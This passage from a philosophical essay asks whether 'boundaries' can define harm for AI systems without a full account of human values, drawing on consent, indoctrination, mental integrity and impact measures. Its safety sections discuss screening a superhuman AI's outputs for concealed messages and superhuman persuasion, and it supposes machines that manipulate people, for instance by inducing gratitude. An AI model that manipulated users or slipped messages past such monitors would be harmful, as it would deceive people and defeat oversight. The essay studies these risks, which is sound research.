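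A third patient is also unconscious and would also refuse treatment if he were awake, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him, and most readers will probably agree. Yet the premise that the patient would consent is as false of him as it is of the Christian Scientist. Enoch doesn't think the difference depends on whether the patients would be glad afterwards either, because it remains even if both would be glad.

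Enoch's explanation is that the fear is superficial, whereas the faith is a deep commitment. The anxious man would like to be rid of his fear, while the Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and be guided by it, so overriding it is an attack on who she is. On this view, hypothetical consent matters because it usually reveals a person's deep commitments. Enoch tests the idea on a weak-willed Christian Scientist who would give in and ask for the blood if he were awake. His deep commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent favours it. Enoch finds the case unclear and takes this as a sign that both matter.

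Hypothetical consent is to a large extent a preference under another name. To apply Enoch's version, the doctors need to know what the patient wants and which of her wants she endorses. Both are harder to observe than a Markov blanket, and Critch hoped to avoid relying on facts of this kind. But hypothetical consent requires much less than a full value specification. The doctors only need to know whether this patient would agree to this treatment. They don't have to decide whether her religion is true or whether her life is worth more than her faith.

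### Whose decision it is

Hypothetical consent has a narrower use than actual consent. Enoch distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. *Nonalienation* is living by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is having the last word on certain matters. His example of sovereignty is a father whose daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. None of the father's deep commitments concerns salt, but it is his dinner, so she should pass the salt if he insists. She can't justify refusing by pointing out that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

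Treating someone as they would have wished can protect them from alienation, but it doesn't let them make the final decision. This explains why hypothetical consent seems adequate for an unconscious patient, who can't decide at the moment, but hopeless as a defence for someone who has sex with a person who said no. It also explains the force of the Catherine Shine case, since she was conscious and refused the tube, even if she would have accepted it on a calmer day.

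An example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, which Enoch discusses, suggests that the distinction matters even when nobody has refused. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you could predict the colleague's answer perfectly, you wouldn't have permission, because the colleague cares partly about being asked.

The man at the bridge is awake and objecting, so sovereignty is at stake for him too. One defence of the stranger is that the man decided to cross a safe bridge, and this bridge is not safe. Enoch allows something similar for a composer who has made a slip in her score, since correcting it may carry out her decision instead of replacing it. But if she looks at the note and insists that it is right, changing it does not respect her sovereignty. Similarly, once an interpreter has explained the danger to the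 man, the stranger can no longer appeal to what he would say. Respecting the man's sovereignty then means letting go of him if he still wants to cross.

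## Teaching and changes to a person's values

An interpreter who tells a man that a bridge is unsafe changes what he believes about the bridge but not what he wants. Teachers often change what their pupils want as well. A girl who starts school at five may leave at eighteen caring about justice, Bach or the national football team, and she will use those values to judge whether school was good for her. Surgery usually leaves a patient's values as they were, even though it bypasses her senses, while teaching works through the senses and may change the pupil's values.

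### Why bits and permission both fail

Infiltration is zero for every lesson, because it excludes information that arrives through the passive boundary. Counting that information too would not reliably separate teaching from indoctrination. Suppose eight cults recruit in a city, each with its own doctrine, and a young man is equally likely to meet any of them. After he converts, his beliefs carry 3 bits about which recruiter he met. Eight arithmetic teachers would all tell him that seven eights are 56, so that belief would carry no information about which teacher he had. But if the eight teachers each taught a different foreign language, what their pupils learned would also carry 3 bits, and a dictatorship that printed one doctrine in every schoolbook would score 0.

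Consent does no better. The refusal test asks whether a person agreed to something and whether a "no" would have stopped it.

| | Agreed beforehand? | Would a no have stopped it? | Glad afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory arithmetic | Often not | No | Usually |
| Moral upbringing | Too young to ask | No | Usually |
| Talking therapy an adult asked for | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A cult's course an adult signed up for | Yes | Yes | If it works |

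By this test, the cult is acceptable and the arithmetic lesson is not. The willing recruit is a realistic case. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, quotes the philosophers Callan and Arena, who observe that some victims voluntarily enter the places where they are indoctrinated.

Even if the recruit is free to withdraw at every moment, as Sun requires for touching, by the third weekend he may no longer want to leave, because the course has changed the values that would have led him to refuse. Hypothetical consent has the same problem, since we would have to decide whether to imagine him answering with his old values or his new ones.

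### Critch on changing preferences

Critch describes letting someone else change your preferences as a profound kind of vulnerability and a way of opening a boundary. He asks when such changes are good, and whether the question even makes sense. For beliefs, Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks a new restaurant is as likely to be good as bad, and then a friend who is four times as likely to praise a good restaurant as a bad one praises it. By Bayes' theorem, she should raise her probability that the restaurant is good from 50% to 80%. There is no theorem for working out how much more she should like opera because her friend likes it.

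Critch says that if we had principles for preferences like those for beliefs, we could ask AI systems to respect them. He wonders where we could get such principles, other than by consulting the preferences we already have. By that method, the recruit could use their new preferences to approve the process that produced them.

Critch himself suggests that two agents who want the same things get along more easily, so it helps a society hold together if its members pick up preferences from one another. He thinks people do this, though probably not in the best possible way. Beliefs and moral judgements "slosh around" between them with little regard for evidence. He compares this exchange to an embryo, whose cells open and close channels to their neighbours as they build a body. He hopes that understanding the general pattern might show researchers when people should let preferences flow in and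 out of themselves. He also sees a parallel with *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, which he describes as the system opening its own boundary.

This plausibly explains why people are open to influence at all. It is less useful for telling good influence from bad, since the members of a cult may cooperate better than any school class. The embryo is also a troubling model, because human fingers separate when the cells between them are programmed to die, which benefits the body but not those cells. A rule based on cooperation would need to limit what a group may do to its members. Critch's wider theory would presumably set that limit at the members' boundaries, but we would still need to decide which changes of preference violate a boundary.

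### The route into the mind

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who argue for a right to control one's own mind, distinguish indirect from direct interventions (quoted in Ligthart 2025, *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*). *Indirect* interventions reach a person through the senses and then psychological processing, even if the person never notices them. *Direct* interventions, such as drugs and electrodes, reach the brain by some other route. An observer could apply this distinction by looking only at causes, and it is close to Critch's distinction between what passes through the passive boundary and what doesn't.

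Bublitz and Merkel think it matters how an influence reaches the mind, because people have most control over what they consciously perceive. As *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* explains the idea, a person can question what she hears before it becomes one of her beliefs, but she can't do that with an electric current.

Douglas and Forsberg (2021) compare two cases in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*. In one, a barista thinks a customer seems sad and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee. In the other, a barista thinks a customer seems wheezy and slips in an asthma drug. The two drugs interfere with the body about equally, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way. One explanation is a right to *mental integrity*, a right against certain kinds of interference with a person's mind without consent. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that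 a persuasive argument would infringe this right, however much it changed someone.

The distinction between direct and indirect interventions does not separate indoctrination from teaching arithmetic, because both consist mostly of talking and so count as indirect. *Losing Meaning* also classes psychotherapy as indirect, in contrast to drugs such as Prozac, yet a depressed patient may reasonably choose either.

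*An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* gives the best counterexample. A man called Lucien is asleep and having gloomy dreams. Someone plays a sound like the buzzing of a lamp that was on when he recently had good news, and the association cheers up his dream. The sound enters through his ears and works by a mental process, but he has no chance to assess it. It seems to interfere with his mind much as brain stimulation would. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* describes a waking version, in which seeing a certain colour triggers an unconscious process that dampens aggression.

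Ligthart also objects on legal grounds to Ienca and Andorno's view that a threat to mental integrity must be direct, unauthorised and harmful, arguing that this would narrow existing rights. The European Court of Human Rights has found that publishing defamatory statements and sexual photographs harmed people's psychological integrity, and lawyers treat indoctrination and re-education camps as standard examples of violations of freedom of thought. The harm condition would also permit someone to make a stranger happier by secretly passing a current through his brain.

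Ligthart prefers a right against any *significant* mental interference without consent, though a state could still justify such interference with a good enough purpose. That right covers the cult, at least if the recruit's agreement wasn't valid. It also seems to cover ten years of compulsory schooling, which is among the most significant forms of mental interference. A government would then have to show that the schooling is justified, and so would need a view of what children should become. Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, answers critics who consider such a right superfluous, because more familiar rights already give the same protection, and too demanding, because people influence each other's minds all the time.

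### Dalrymple on persuasion

Dalrymple's definition of piercing has the same gap, as he conceded when asked about adverts. He calls this a weak point of the boundaries concept and wants further criteria, which would also cover persuasion by machines that are far better at it than people.

Dalrymple suggests two remedies. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Isolated AI systems of roughly human ability would inspect each action the stronger system proposed and reject any that they could interpret as a message with real content. The other is to use a criterion for deception proposed by the writer Mariven. Dalrymple warns that this criterion requires modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which isn't entirely accurate as science. He would like to see more proposals.

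A commenter replied that the ban was probably not a realistic option, because companies and governments were already using such systems against each other and advertisers have a direct incentive to get past people's boundaries. The ban also doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. It would stop a superhuman arithmetic tutor as well as a superhuman recruiter, and a system that had found a cure for cancer couldn't explain it to a patient. That may be acceptable as an emergency measure. The deception criterion is more selective, but it only covers influence that works through false beliefs. A recruiter can strongly influence lonely people by telling them true things in a carefully chosen order, and a loot box (a randomised prize in a computer game) can keep a child playing for hours even though she knows the odds.

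### Reasons

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), which includes loot boxes among its examples, Douglas argues for a right against some changes made to our minds by processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Brain stimulation without consent is the clearest case, but subliminal images and conditioning can also infringe the right, even though they work through the senses. This account handles Lucien's case better, because the buzzing sound gives him no reason to be cheerful.

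Part of the difference between teaching and indoctrination can be tested by changing the evidence and seeing whether the person's belief changes. A pupil who understands multiplication will say that seven rows of eight beads contain 56. If someone removes a bead and she counts again, her confidence that there are 56 might fall from 99% to 2%. If a cult recruit is 99% sure of his leader both before and after the leader's date for the end of the world passes quietly, the evidence made no difference to him.

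But the recruit's beliefs do respond to the word of someone he trusts. If the leader announced a new date, the recruit would quickly believe it. The pupil also relies on trust when she believes what her teacher says about the melting point of lead without melting any. A causal model can show whom each of them believes, but we need a view about who deserves to be believed to call the teacher's word a reason and the leader's word a mere influence.

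A teacher who gives students arguments for a belief may still be indoctrinating them. Callan and Arena point out that the most flagrant indoctrinators often teach chains of reasoning, including standard rebuttals of heresy. Ranalli adds that their students can then engage rationally with some criticisms, yet we would still say they had been indoctrinated.

Requiring reasons also condemns too much. Children often learn their times tables by chanting. Callan and Arena note that a teacher could instead derive every product by reasoning, though it would be tedious, so nobody can excuse the chanting as unavoidable. Moral upbringing depends on such methods even more. In *Making Children Moral*, Hand distinguishes *moral inquiry*, which investigates morality rationally, from *moral formation*, which shapes a child's intentions, feelings and habits. A father who asks his son how he would like it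 if someone hit him relies on sentiment as well as logic. In *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, Merry remarks that such an appeal is often hard to tell from guilt or social pressure.

Sonia Pavel, a political philosopher, takes this further in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026). One of her examples is a teacher in Idaho who got into trouble for a classroom sign saying that everyone was welcome. Pavel asks what it would mean for seven-year-olds to believe this with an open mind, ready to revise it given contrary evidence. The school is still trying to develop their ability to weigh evidence, which grows out of language, habits and attachments that no child adopted for reasons. She concludes that any definition of indoctrination will include some of what every education needs, and that trying to draw a line between indoctrination and education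 is wrong-headed.

I think the first conclusion is right and the second goes too far, though that is a judgement about cases, not a proof. We can ask whether teaching that bypasses reason leaves the pupil better at reasoning, as learning to read does, or worse, as learning to fear every doubt does.

The same question helps with therapy. A man who is terrified of spiders usually knows that most of them are harmless, but he is still afraid. A therapist who gradually gets him used to spiders makes his fear fit his beliefs better, though not by giving him reasons. Aversion therapy, which links a temptation to something unpleasant, also works by conditioning. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* gives it as an example of interference that many people would find troubling if a state imposed it on offenders, even if it did no harm. But we need a standard of good reasoning to say which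 of the two therapies improves someone's reasoning.

Even the size of a mental change depends partly on such judgements. In "Protecting Minds" (2026), a short piece about his book, Thomas Douglas suggests that the belief that science is reliable is important because so many other beliefs depend on it. An observer could trace that dependence. But he thinks an attachment to a long-dead friend may be important just because the person regards it as important, even if it hardly affects the rest of her mind. A drug that erased the attachment would count as almost harmless if harm were measured by causal influence.

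### What the teacher intends

Perhaps the difference lies in the teacher's aims. The philosopher John White distinguished four things a teacher might want:

1. The child can repeat some words.
2. The child believes a proposition.
3. The child believes it so firmly that nothing will shake the belief.
4. The child believes it if and only if she sees good grounds for it.

White held that only the third is an intention to indoctrinate. On his view, a teacher who has children chant their times tables is not indoctrinating them, because she presumably wouldn't mind if they later checked the answers.

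Callan and Arena argue that a teacher can intentionally give pupils an unshakeable belief without indoctrinating them. Their example is a teacher who explains, by careful reasoning about divisibility, why 2 is the only even prime number. Even if nothing will ever shake her pupils' belief, and she wanted them to be certain, it would be odd to say she had indoctrinated them. The philosopher Ivan Snook avoids this objection by saying that indoctrinators intend their pupils to believe something *regardless of the evidence*.

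Few indoctrinators would recognise themselves in that description, because most are sincere. A teacher who grew up inside a movement may welcome discussion because she is certain that every honest argument will end in the movement's favour, and she may present the alternatives so badly that it always does. She intends her pupils to see good grounds for their beliefs, but they still become closed-minded. Another teacher may believe none of the doctrine and recite it only to keep his job. He does not intend to shape his pupils' beliefs, but they may become closed-minded too.

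Many cult leaders mean well, as therapists usually do. Intention matters when we decide whom to blame, but it seems to be the wrong basis for judging what happened to the pupil. An AI system could also talk a million people into something without intending to in any ordinary sense.

### Whether the lesson is true

In another of Snook's examples, a head teacher hears that a class is chanting. He goes back to his desk if the children are chanting the spelling of "enough", but he may start to worry if they are chanting that the prime minister is a scoundrel. The method is the same in both cases, so his worry must be about what the children are learning.

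Truth doesn't reliably separate teaching from indoctrination, although it is the simplest standard and arithmetic easily meets it. A geography teacher in 1900 who said that the continents had never moved was teaching a falsehood, but was passing on the best knowledge of the day and not indoctrinating anyone. Someone can also instil a truth by bad means. If the cult happened to be right that the city's water was contaminated, its recruits would hold a true belief, but they would have held it just as firmly if the water had been clean. Ranalli allows that drilling children to dismiss flat-earth theories may be innocuous, so truth might excuse some indoctrination, but it would still be indoctrination.

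An observer with a good enough model of the world could check claims about water and continents without a theory of value, but could not check moral claims that way. Hand describes the resulting problem for teachers in *Moral education and indoctrination*. If reasonable people disagree about what morality requires and why, it is hard to see how teachers can get children to accept moral standards except by indoctrination. In *A Theory of Moral Education*, he answers that the disagreement doesn't extend to some basic standards, which have a robust justification. He thinks schools should teach those as correct and leave controversial ones open. Clayton and Stevens reply that reasonable disagreement is irrelevant, and that Hand's justification for morality, which appeals to a kind of social contract, is in tension with his ban on indoctrination. Hand's answer matches how most parents behave,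 since they teach that cruelty is wrong and are less dogmatic about eating meat, but anyone using it has to know which moral standards are justified.

Feelings and habits aren't true or false, so they need a wider standard. *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation* proposes that we wrong children if we shape them to diverge significantly from the dispositions they have most reason to have. For example, a disposition to jump off cliffs is bad mainly because it will get someone killed for no good reason, whatever its effect on his beliefs. This standard classifies all the test cases correctly, provided we already know what people have reason to care about. Of all the proposed standards, it comes closest to a full specification of values.

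### Changing one's mind later

A more modest standard requires only that the pupil can later revise what she learned. Lewin (2024), in *Religious influence and its protection*, argues that an educator should influence a pupil while also protecting her from that influence. Religious parents might do this by telling a child both what they believe and what other people believe, which Merry thinks parents owe their children anyway. Merry holds that someone can lead an autonomous life while keeping beliefs that no evidence could test, such as a belief in the power of prayer, as long as she can reflect on them.

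This approach is attractive for AI systems because an engineer could state much of it in causal terms. The engineer could estimate, before and after a course, the chance that a pupil would give up a belief after meeting strong objections. A fall from 60% to 1% would be a warning sign.

Good teaching sometimes should leave almost no chance that the student will later change their mind. A good lesson on prime numbers does this, and many parents hope that their children will never come to think torture is fun, however clever the argument for it. The fact that someone could escape a teaching also doesn't show that the teaching was acceptable. Natacha Tormey, who grew up in a Christian cult, left at eighteen and still calls what it did to her indoctrination.

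A pupil's readiness to revise her beliefs doesn't guarantee good teaching either, since a perfect recruit will drop any belief the moment the leader tells him to. We want a pupil to change her mind when she has good reason to, and "good reason" isn't a causal term. Pavel suspects that people applying these tests would be less wary of closed-minded devotion to liberty and autonomy than of closed-minded devotion to a religion.

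### Gratitude

If we can't judge the teaching by its method or its doctrine, we might wait and ask the pupil. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, a philosophy paper about restricting people's liberty for their own good, considers something like this. Children lack some of the abilities they need for rational decisions, so parents have to interfere. Dworkin suggests that parents are limited by the idea that the child will eventually see that they were right. He describes parental interference as a wager on this later recognition. He calls the recognition *future-oriented consent*, meaning consent based on what the child will come to welcome, whatever she says now.

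*The Duty Against Paternalism* also allows that consent to an intervention might come after it. This fits a girl who cries on the way to school and at thirty is glad that she can read, but it also fits the cult recruit who is later grateful. If 85 out of 100 former pupils are grateful for their schooling and 99 out of 100 recruits are grateful for theirs, the cult does better than the school by this standard. A machine that maximised later gratitude would have a reason to teach gratitude directly.

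Dworkin doesn't offer future-oriented consent as a test of indoctrination, and he is wary of extending it too far. Some philosophers have argued that adults share children's deficiencies, so forcing adults to do what they would do if fully rational doesn't really oppose their will. Dworkin rejects this argument and prefers to admit that such force is interference. He also warns that a dispute about what rational people would agree to may really be a disagreement about values.

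One of Dworkin's examples suggests a repair. A man refuses to wear a seat belt because he finds it a nuisance. Dworkin thinks that if the man were badly injured in a crash, he would admit that the nuisance wasn't so bad. The crash, not the seat-belt law, would change his mind. So we might count later approval only when the intervention didn't produce the standard by which the person approves. To check what caused the approval, an observer could ask whether someone who had never had the intervention would endorse its results by the same standard.

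One test of a change to a person is whether people who haven't undergone it can see its appeal. Teaching arithmetic passes, because a woman who never learned it can still want to know whether her employer has paid her correctly. Most therapy also passes, since a man who fears spiders wants to be rid of the fear before he starts. A cult fails if people outside it see nothing attractive in its members' lives.

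The independent standard fails for moral upbringing. Someone who had grown up without any moral teaching would have little sympathy for others and might see no point in acquiring more. Dworkin quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation." Mill thought that those who most need to become wiser usually want it least. If he is right, the independent standard excludes some of the best things that education does. But if we drop the standard to include them, a recruiter can also use Mill's remark to claim that outsiders are in no position to judge.

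Asking the earlier self instead works in some cases. Dworkin recalls Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Similarly, an adult who fears being drawn into a cult could ask her friends to ignore her conversion. This doesn't work for a four-year-old, who has no earlier self with considered views to give such an order.

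### The open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a way to protect the adult a child will become without asking what that adult will approve of. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he describes *rights in trust*, such as the right to choose a career, a religion or a spouse. A small child can't yet exercise these rights, but her parents can violate them in advance by closing off the options before she grows up. Feinberg discusses a 1972 case in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He thought education should send a child into adult life with as many opportunities open as possible.

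On this view, teaching arithmetic is easy to justify because so many occupations need it, and a cult that cuts children off from outsiders clearly wrongs them. Dworkin similarly argues, from Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery, that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person. *Wrongful Influence in Educational Contexts* (2022) bases children's claims partly on their interest in prospective autonomy and partly on their wellbeing.

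The idea of an open future resembles empowerment, and it has the same problem of how to count options. The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that nobody can keep every option open, and that trying to may deprive a child of something. A child who spends a month on each of thirty activities can no longer become a concert soloist, because she would have had to start early. Growing up inside a religion may also give a child something that a brief introduction to every religion can't. Parents who choose between depth and breadth need some idea of which lives are worth keeping available.

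Lopez (2012), in a dissertation on indoctrination, goes further and calls institutional education indoctrinative in its conception. If that is right, an entirely open future was never possible. Feinberg's principle can still apply as a matter of degree, because being raised to speak Dutch rules out far fewer options than being raised to believe that all outsiders are demons.

Feinberg saw a deeper difficulty in leaving the choice to the future adult, because who that adult will be depends on the child's upbringing. His answer was to protect the adult who would emerge if the child's basic options stayed open and her growth was natural and unforced. This is clear enough in the most extreme cases. In other cases, we have to rely on "unforced" to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, as we relied on "good reasons" earlier, because every child grows up under somebody's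 influence.

### Becoming someone else

Adults meet the same difficulty when they choose for themselves. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful but that you can't understand it while you are human. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if you can't know what it is like until you have had it, and *personally transformative* if it changes your core preferences. When an experience is both, you can't judge how good it would be for you in the usual way, by imagining the outcome and weighing it by your own values. Her main real example is having a first child.

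This problem affects informed consent as well as approval afterwards. The recruit could read every leaflet before the first weekend and still not know what belonging would be like. The same is true of a patient entering long-term therapy, who may come out wanting a different marriage.

Some critics reply that you don't need to imagine an experience to choose it sensibly, because you can look at how it turned out for other people like you. That is reasonable for parenthood, since many of the people who report on it have regrets. It is much less reassuring in the vampire and cult cases, where everyone who could report has already changed. Paul doubts that following the statistics is enough even for parenthood, because it means setting aside your own perspective on a decision about your own life. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become. Another reply is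 that some reasons don't depend on what an experience is like. A woman can decline to become a vampire because she objects to drinking blood, even if she would enjoy the taste afterwards.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of your past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman now rates life as a vampire at −10, but would rate it at +20 after becoming one. With equal weights the average is +5, so she should accept. If the transformation instead made her rate it at +50, the average would rise to +20, and her present objection would prevail only if it got more than five-sixths of the weight. Pettigrew's method is meant for people making their own decisions. If a machine used it to decide how to change someone else, it could improve its score just by making the new preferences stronger.

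We could refuse to count the views of future selves whose values came from manipulation, but then we need to define manipulation, and it is hard to do that without judging whose view is distorted. A severely depressed woman believes that nothing is worth doing and sees no point in treatment. Six months after treatment, she is grateful for it. A contented cult recruit is grateful too, and he had objected to joining no more strongly than she had objected to treatment. Most of us side with her later self and his earlier one because we think depression distorted her view of her life and the cult distorted his.

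## Whether a working criterion needs a full account of values

Trusting the depressed woman's gratitude over the cult recruit's takes a prior view of what makes a life go well. Nearly every criterion so far has needed some judgement of this kind, and a critic of boundaries can turn the pattern into an argument:

1. To sort helpful crossings from harmful ones, one has to rank the states they produce.
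2. Flows of information and relations of cause and effect supply no ranking.
3. So the ranking has to come from somewhere else.
4. A ranking adequate to medicine, teaching and rescue is as rich as human values.
5. So any working criterion contains a full value specification.

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions. To avoid them, someone who wants to define harm by boundaries has to reject step 1, 2 or 4, or show that step 5 doesn't follow.

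### Rules that don't rank outcomes

Step 1 is too strong if the aim is only to prevent catastrophes, because a safety rule may forbid some good acts. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis relies on this, since it concerns only prohibitions that would make humanity's survival very probable. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna gave a similar reason for studying the side effects of AI systems. She said it is hard to specify exactly what people want, but it may be easier to capture a general rule such as "have a low impact". A machine that followed the rule might fail to do what we wanted, but it wouldn't cause a catastrophe such as turning the Earth into paperclips.

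Krakovna's measure of impact, *relative reachability*, compares the states a machine can still reach after acting with those it could have reached after doing nothing. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so it receives a penalty. If somebody can mend the vase in n steps, the reachability of a whole vase is γⁿ, where γ is a discount below 1. With γ = 0.9 and a 20-step repair, reachability falls from 1 to about 0.12.

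The comparison with doing nothing is there to prevent a strange kind of interference. A machine rewarded only for keeping as many states reachable as possible has a reason to take away a sandwich that a man is about to eat, because nobody can do anything else with it once he has eaten it. Under relative reachability, the machine gains nothing by taking the sandwich, since the man would have eaten it if the machine had done nothing.

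A plain count of lost states treats removing a tumour like the loss of the vase, because the surgery makes every state in which the patient has that tumour harder to reach. Krakovna would fix this by giving the states different weights. She thinks an impact measure containing no human values probably can't be useful, a point she credits to the researcher Rohin Shah, but she doesn't regard this as a serious defect. A separate, readable term for "low impact" might still make a machine's goals easier to inspect, even if it reflected people's preferences.

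Some forum critics claim more generally that any criterion that ignores what is inside a person will be too weak or too strict. One critic argued that no measure of impact can be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still let an AI system do useful things. To illustrate a related worry, the critic described people who value human superiority at games so highly that the Go program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe for them. A measure that doesn't depend on values has to treat AlphaGo the same way for them as for us.

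The critic offered this as a conjecture. The designer of one such measure replied that people easily mistake not seeing how to do something for its being impossible. The warning is fair, but the conjecture fits the case of the surgeon and the tumour. A designer who accepts a strict rule also has to decide how strict it may be, and safety alone can't settle that, because a rule against all action would be perfectly safe. Delaying a new cure for a year and banning all surgery are both cautious, and choosing between them means comparing their results.

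Consent also avoids step 1, because the patient ranks the outcomes and the surgeon only needs her answer. Some forum critics object that if consent determines which acts are allowed, the boundary is unnecessary. A boundary at the skin doesn't protect a man from someone who destroys his food. If we widen it to cover everything he depends on, his neighbours cross it whenever they buy the last loaf in the shop or build a shed that shades his garden. Nobody wants to forbid these acts, so we say that he implicitly consents to them by living among other people. But then implied consent, rather than the boundary, determines which acts are allowed.

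The objection seems right about a membrane that covers everything a person cares about, but a narrower one still settles whose consent an act requires. If two people care deeply about the same historical monument and want incompatible things done with it, the wide membrane would give both a veto, and neither plan could go ahead. Their bodies don't overlap, so each can have a veto over surgery on their own body without contradiction.

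To show how much disagreement such a division can accommodate, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a kind, law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their garages. A liberal neighbour can think this is a complete waste and still leave them alone, because what they do with their own property is their business. Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do in their own space "meddling preferences". A society that sets these aside can protect the sect without first agreeing on how good paperclips are.

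But someone has to decide where the boundaries lie. Carlsmith's list of liberal tests begins with whether the sect breaks any laws or directly hurts anyone, and ends with a placeholder for further criteria that he calls complicated and contested. Parents may decide many things about their children's lives, but they may not torture a child in their living room. Carlsmith observes that when we approve of breaking into such a space, it is often to stop another violation inside it. A social worker who enters the house therefore has to judge that the child's boundary matters more than the parents', and can't settle that question by pointing to the parents' refusal.

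### Death and self-maintenance

The relabelling argument supports step 2 by showing that a single change can look the same whether it is a cure or an injury. Over many steps, the two stop looking the same. Suppose an observer watches people move between two unlabelled states, A and B. Each year 1% of the people in A move to B, and nobody moves back. If one state is death, it must be B. The observer may also notice that people in A heal their cuts and keep their temperature steady, while nothing in B works to keep things as they are.

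So we can distinguish life from death by their causes, and step 2 would be false if it denied this. But that distinction doesn't show which state is better. A child who learns to read also enters a state that almost nobody leaves, and so does a patient whose cancer never returns. If being unable to leave a state made it bad, a lasting cure would be worse than a temporary one.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, goes further and points out that every action is, strictly speaking, irreversible. Because of the second law of thermodynamics, a robot crossing a room never leaves it exactly as it was. A designer who wants the robot to avoid irreversible changes has to care about the vase and ignore the convection currents in the air. Krakovna recalls another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool.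 If the water is ordinary, probably nobody minds, but if it is some special kind, the loss may matter a great deal, even though the splash can be much the same.

Armstrong uses a joke to argue that a machine can't avoid choosing between values by having a low impact under all of them. In the joke, an AI system has four possible outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and its designers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. We would all much prefer the light, but under some possible set of values a yellow light in that room is worse than anything else, and the war is the low-impact option. A system that had to satisfy every possible set of values could therefore neither turn on the light nor start the war.

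Self-maintenance doesn't provide a ranking either, because tumours, addictions and cults also maintain themselves. A clinic that cures a heroin addict breaks up a pattern that was very good at maintaining itself. We approve because we value the man over the addiction. Step 2 therefore still holds, but we might need to add only a very small value judgement. If we say only that this man's survival is good, the direction of time and the facts about his body determine much of the rest of the ranking.

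### How much has to be added

That makes step 4 the most important premise. Armstrong accepts that a formal safety measure needs some human values, but he denies that it needs them all. People of all political and moral views can agree that a low-impact robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't protect convection currents, because this rule is compatible with many different complete sets of values. Armstrong therefore thinks defining low impact is strictly easier than defining a goal that a machine could safely maximise.

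After many failed attempts of his own, he believes that choosing the right facts to protect is much harder than the rest of the problem, while other researchers think they can add it later. One commenter suggested that the two sides might want different levels of confidence. The commenter thought informal reasoning could give us good grounds to expect a safe result but couldn't bring the chance of failure below one in a billion.

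The case of the singer with the throat tumour shows how many rankings of outcomes a thin norm can rule out. Suppose she has five possible outcomes: cured with her voice, cured without it, ill with her voice, ill without it, and dead. There are 120 ways to rank them. If we assume that death is the worst, 24 remain. If we add that, other things being equal, health is better than illness and keeping her voice is better than losing it, only two remain. They differ on whether it is better for her to be cured without her voice or ill with it.

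Choosing one of those two rankings still doesn't settle what the surgeon should do, because the outcomes are uncertain. The operation gives the singer a 90% chance of living without her voice, while refusing it gives her a 50% chance of living with it. If death counts as zero, refusing is better for her when life with her voice is worth more than 1.8 times life without it (0.9 ÷ 0.5). No norm that everyone shares could determine how much more she values life with her voice. But she can make the comparison herself, and the surgeon doesn't need to know the figure.

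So a criterion can combine a thin norm with consent. The norm covers the unconscious man whose heart has stopped, and consent covers the singer. Step 4 is probably true of a criterion that has to settle every case, but it doesn't follow for one under which the people concerned decide the hard cases. This still leaves people who can't decide and for whom the thin norm gives no clear answer, such as F, whose doctors wanted to sterilise her, and any child whose parents are choosing a school.

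Miyazono, the commenter who asked what toxins one may feed somebody, raised two more corner cases in response to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. The first is when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. The second is whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries depend on life continuing.

How full an account of values we need depends on the case. For toxins, we might need only a threshold for the risk that people may impose on each other without asking, since nobody can ask permission before breathing out carbon dioxide in a crowded room. Setting that threshold is a small value judgement, and a drinker can still decide for himself how much alcohol he wants above it. In euthanasia, the thin norm that death is the worst outcome conflicts with the patient's own request. We need a rule about which takes priority, and people who agree about most other things disagree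 about that rule.

The fetus is a harder case, because a surgeon who operates on a pregnant woman has to know whether there are one or two patients. The woman's consent settles the matter only if there is one patient. This is a problem for a criterion based on boundaries, but a full account of human wellbeing would have the same problem, because a ranking of what is good for people doesn't help until we know who counts as a person.

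Miyazono thought that boundaries found in nature might be enough for preserving life, and that elsewhere we could choose among several possible boundaries. Property lines and the powers of towns already vary with culture and local law. A designer could program a system to respect whatever boundaries the law currently protects, which would make the system easier to deploy but would also commit it to the law's mistakes.

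Dalrymple would protect some things, such as clean air, separately from boundaries, and the list of them is meant to be "tractably small". If it is, step 4 is false for his purposes, but we can't tell how small the list is until somebody writes it out. The criteria in this table differ in how much they require someone to add.

| Criterion | What someone has to supply | Pairs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
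| Infiltration | A division of the world into four parts, and probabilities for its possible histories | All four |
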